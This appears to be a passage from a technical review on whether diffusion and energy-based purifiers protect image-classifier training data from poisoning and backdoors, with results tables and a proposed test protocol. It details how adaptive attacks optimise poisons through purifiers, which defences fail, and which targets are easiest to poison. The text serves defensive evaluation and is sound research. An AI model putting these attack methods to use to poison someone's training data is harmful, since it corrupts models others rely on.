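ξ_i stands for all the random noise the purifier uses on image i. The attacker has to choose δ before the defender draws that noise. Whatever remains of the perturbation after purification must then steer a whole training run towards the error the attacker wants. An attacker at test time has to mislead an already trained classifier on only one image.

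The computation is slow but feasible. Gradient Matching adjusts 500 images for 250 steps from each of eight random starts, so the purifier would have to process a million images. At the speeds Bhat and colleagues measured, that takes about 5 hours with the EBM and 23 hours with the diffusion model. Computing gradients back through the chain might triple or quadruple the time, to three or four days for diffusion. Repeating the diffusion run for 100 targets would take one chip about a year, which may be why nobody has done it.

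Other features of the training-time setting favour the attacker. The purifier may be a public model, which the attacker can download and test attacks on. The defender purifies each image only once, so it can't correct a bad random result by voting over several purified copies. Any poison that gets through stays in the dataset for every model trained on it.

The attacker may also benefit from having many poisons act together. Liu and Wei compared test-time perturbations optimised for different random draws of a diffusion purifier and found an average correlation of only 0.08. Averaging the gradient over many draws raised the correlation with the best perturbation for a particular draw to 0.17. A correlation this weak helps little in attacking a single test image. But 500 poisons receive 500 independent draws, so the small effects that favour the attacker could add up while the rest partly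 cancel.

### Keeping the random draws secret

A defender can make the attack harder by keeping the purifier's random seed secret. Liu and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images protected by a 100-step diffusion purifier, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The classifier correctly labelled 71.9% of the images when the attacker and defender used different noise, but only 23.7% when the attacker knew the defender's noise. With 50 steps and known noise, accuracy was 8.6%. The standard setting for purifying training data is 75 steps, between these two.

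*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that purifiers lose most of their robustness only when the attacker knows all the random draws. For a standard diffusion model, these are the initial noise and the noise added during denoising. Researchers often publish their random seeds so that others can reproduce their results, but a defender who did so before collecting the data would lose this protection.

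### How stronger attacks lowered test-time robustness

Test-time purifiers looked strong until researchers attacked them with more accurate gradients. Many earlier evaluations relied on a shortcut called BPDA because computing gradients through a long chain of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. BPDA runs the real purifier but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged. Nie and colleagues instead computed the gradient with a numerical method that is exact in theory but can be inaccurate in practice.

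In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim computed gradients directly through the denoising steps. When memory ran out, they used fewer steps to remove the same total noise. They also averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. The table shows accuracy in per cent on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Purifier | BPDA attack | Direct gradients |
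|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5 | 46.8 |
| GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| The score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO, which does not use diffusion | 47.2 | 0.0 |

DiffPure had kept 74.4% under Nie and colleagues' gradient method. The purifiers were the same in each comparison, so the lower figures came entirely from better attacks. A separate evaluation in *ADBM* (2024) put DiffPure at 45.8%, close to Lee and Kim's figure.

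Estimates of robustness have continued to fall. In *DiffBreak*, published at NeurIPS 2025, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in earlier gradient code and objected to judging an attack by a single purification. They report that robustness drops below 17.2% once they fix those errors and judge each attack over several purifications. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had also warned in *DiffHammer* that a single evaluation underestimates the risk from attackers who can resubmit an image.

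Resubmission matters less for poisoning, because a dataset purified once gives each poison only one chance to survive purification. A defender who purifies the same scraped images again for each new model gives the attacker more chances. Kassis and colleagues also found that classifying several purified copies and taking the majority answer restored some robustness, but perturbations that vary smoothly across the image defeated even this defence. That result is more worrying for training data, because denoisers tend to keep such patterns in training images too.

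Simple baselines can fail even more completely. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked ImageNet classifiers protected by image compression. With perturbations of 8/255, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.24% under JPEG and about 21% under the compression models with the most realistic output. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), an adaptive attack on images of web-shop pages cut accuracy from 40% to 8% under JPEG and to 12% under added Gaussian noise. JPEG may therefore not match the EBM against an attacker who expects compression, although the two nearly tied on published CIFAR-10 poisons.

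A fair comparison needs an attack suited to each defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA works well against JPEG because JPEG returns nearly the same image. Diffusion changes even clean images substantially, so BPDA gives poor gradients for it. Testing both defences with BPDA would make diffusion look more robust than it is.

### ECLIPSE's adaptive attack

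The clearest attempt at an adaptive test of a training-data purifier comes from Xianlong Wang and colleagues, who designed an attack on their own ECLIPSE. It is the EM attack with a different stand-in classifier, U, and with ECLIPSE's final stage, C, inserted:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(U(C(x+\delta);\,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

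C applies the random greyscale and light noise. U is the denoiser's network with its last layer replaced to output a class. The next table compares the two attacks by the accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | EM | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 25.9 |
| Greyscale | 88.4 | 34.4 |
| Diffusion, listed as AVATAR | 27.5 | 68.0 |
| JPEG | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| Adversarial training | 68.3 | 82.8 |
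| ECLIPSE | 82.8 | 82.6 |

This attack is too weak to support Xianlong Wang and colleagues' conclusion that ECLIPSE is robust to adaptive attacks. U shares the denoiser's architecture but is trained with new weights as a classifier, so the optimisation uses nothing the denoiser has learned. The attacker never adds the diffusion noise or runs a denoising step. Diffusion removes the resulting perturbations much more easily than those of EM, which does not account for the defence.

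The greyscale row shows that an attacker can overcome a defence by optimising perturbations through it. Greyscale conversion almost completely defeats EM, but it fails against perturbations optimised with random greyscale conversion applied. A serious test of ECLIPSE would also include its noising and denoising steps in the attacker's optimisation.

### Protections designed to outlast purification

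People who protect pictures against image generators have gone further in attacking purifiers, because they expect scrapers to purify the pictures. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AntiPure, a method that makes the purifier produce flawed images instead of trying to make an existing protection survive purification.

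The researchers tested AntiPure on photographs of faces. After purifying the photographs, they adapted Stable Diffusion to each person and measured how closely the generated faces matched the real one. Without protection or purification, the similarity score was 0.69. With an earlier protection, Anti-DreamBooth, the score was 0.60 after 10 light purification passes and 0.64 after 40, so the protection faded. With AntiPure, the score instead fell from 0.64 to 0.60. Repeated light passes had worked well against other perturbations, but this result is a reason not to assume that more passes are always safer.

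The effect is modest, however. Yang and colleagues give three reasons why purifiers are hard to attack. A pixel-based diffusion model lacks the easily misled encoder that Stable Diffusion has. Its weights are frozen, so the perturbed images cannot corrupt what it has learned. It also runs only at low noise levels, where the image's overall structure is already fixed. AntiPure can therefore add flaws to fine detail but cannot make a face unrecognisable. It also assumes that the attacker has full access to the purifier.

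*Latent Diffusion Unlearning* tests how much purification its protection can withstand. The generator still failed to learn the person's identity after 150 steps of DiffPure, but succeeded at around 250. The evidence consists of example pictures. These are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so the step counts do not apply directly to CIFAR-10. Purification that strong would also greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy.

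Both methods try to spoil what a generator learns. A poisoner who wants one particular misclassification has a harder task, because the perturbation that remains after purification must point in a chosen direction. The backdoor of Xiang and colleagues comes closer to that aim. After DataElixir cleaned the training data, the backdoor still succeeded on 78%, 51% and 82% of triggered images from three datasets, down from 98%, 72% and 98%. But DataElixir may have left many of these correctly labelled poisons untouched, so the result does not show that the trigger survives a purifier that rewrites every image.

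### Perturbations without a size bound

The limit of 8/255 per pixel is a convention for keeping changes hard to see, and a real attacker can ignore it. A filter that mixes 10% of a neighbouring pixel into each pixel changes a black-and-white edge by about 25/255, three times that limit, but the picture only looks slightly softer. ECLIPSE is weak against class-specific filters. Xianlong Wang and colleagues think this is because diffusion purification in general can remove only perturbations of bounded size.

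DataElixir's diffusion steps removed visible triggers far larger than 8/255, so size alone is probably not the reason. How closely the altered image resembles the natural images the purifier learned from probably matters more. Tests should therefore include filters, colour shifts and smooth patterns as well as larger versions of the usual perturbations.

### Some targets are much easier to poison

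Average success rates can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Gradient Matching on 100 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes. They targeted each of the other nine classes in turn for every image and trained eight models per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

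How often a model labels a target image correctly while training on clean data partly predicts how vulnerable that image is, without the need to run an attack. This score covers 40 passes through the data and is averaged over 100 training runs. Among aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 images with the lowest scores and 47% on the 50 with the highest. The score separates extremes better than it ranks typical images. For 200 randomly chosen targets, its correlation with the success of Gradient Matching was only −0.14, and on Tiny ImageNet it did not work consistently.

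A defence needs to be tested on the images that are easiest to poison, whereas Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks on the hardest. If a tenth of all targets are especially vulnerable, a benchmark of 100 targets contains about ten of them. Even if no attack succeeds, the true success rate on such targets could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 50 targets, five of them vulnerable, it could be as high as 45%.

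These differences may matter more after purification. For images of dogs, Xu and colleagues found almost no gap when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data: the attack's success rates were 96% and 99%. At 0.1%, the rates were 26% for reliably classified images and 66% for the others. Purification also weakens the attack, so a similar gap could appear.

Some attacks would appear to succeed even without poison, because the clean model already gives the attacker's answer. This happened in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and class in Xu and colleagues' larger experiment. They excluded these combinations from one of their analyses, and a test of a purifier should also exclude such cases.

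### A test protocol

A convincing test of a training-data purifier would go through the following steps:

1. **Fix the defence first.** Settle the model, the noise schedule and the number of steps before crafting any poisons. Give the attacker everything except the random seed, then repeat the test with the seed known to see how much depends on secrecy.
2. **Attack the whole process.** Optimise the poisons through the actual noising and denoising, or through the Langevin steps, and average over several random draws. Check that the attack succeeds when the purifier runs for only a few steps. If it fails even then, the attack is probably faulty. Keep increasing the attacker's computation until success stops rising.
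3. **Look for the worst case.** For backdoors, report every class and try stronger triggers at test time. For targeted attacks, choose many vulnerable targets in advance and train several models on each poisoned dataset.
4. **Measure the cost without an attack.** Purify a clean training set, train the same classifier and report its no-attack accuracy on raw test images.
5. **Include simple baselines.** Run JPEG at several quality settings, and plain added noise, with an adaptive attack for each. Compare defences at similar clean accuracy.
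6. **Repeat with different seeds.** Vary both the purifier's noise and the classifier's training, and train for the full 200 passes, since some defences that looked safe after 80 later failed.
7. **Use larger images.** Bhat and colleagues' from-scratch tests went no higher than 64 by 64 pixels, and perturbations are harder to hide with noise in larger images.

Narcissus is a practical attack to start with, because one trigger serves a whole class and the attacker does not have to match gradients for each target. Attacking the EBM would take roughly a quarter of the computation per image that attacking the diffusion model would, if the gradient calculations scale similarly.
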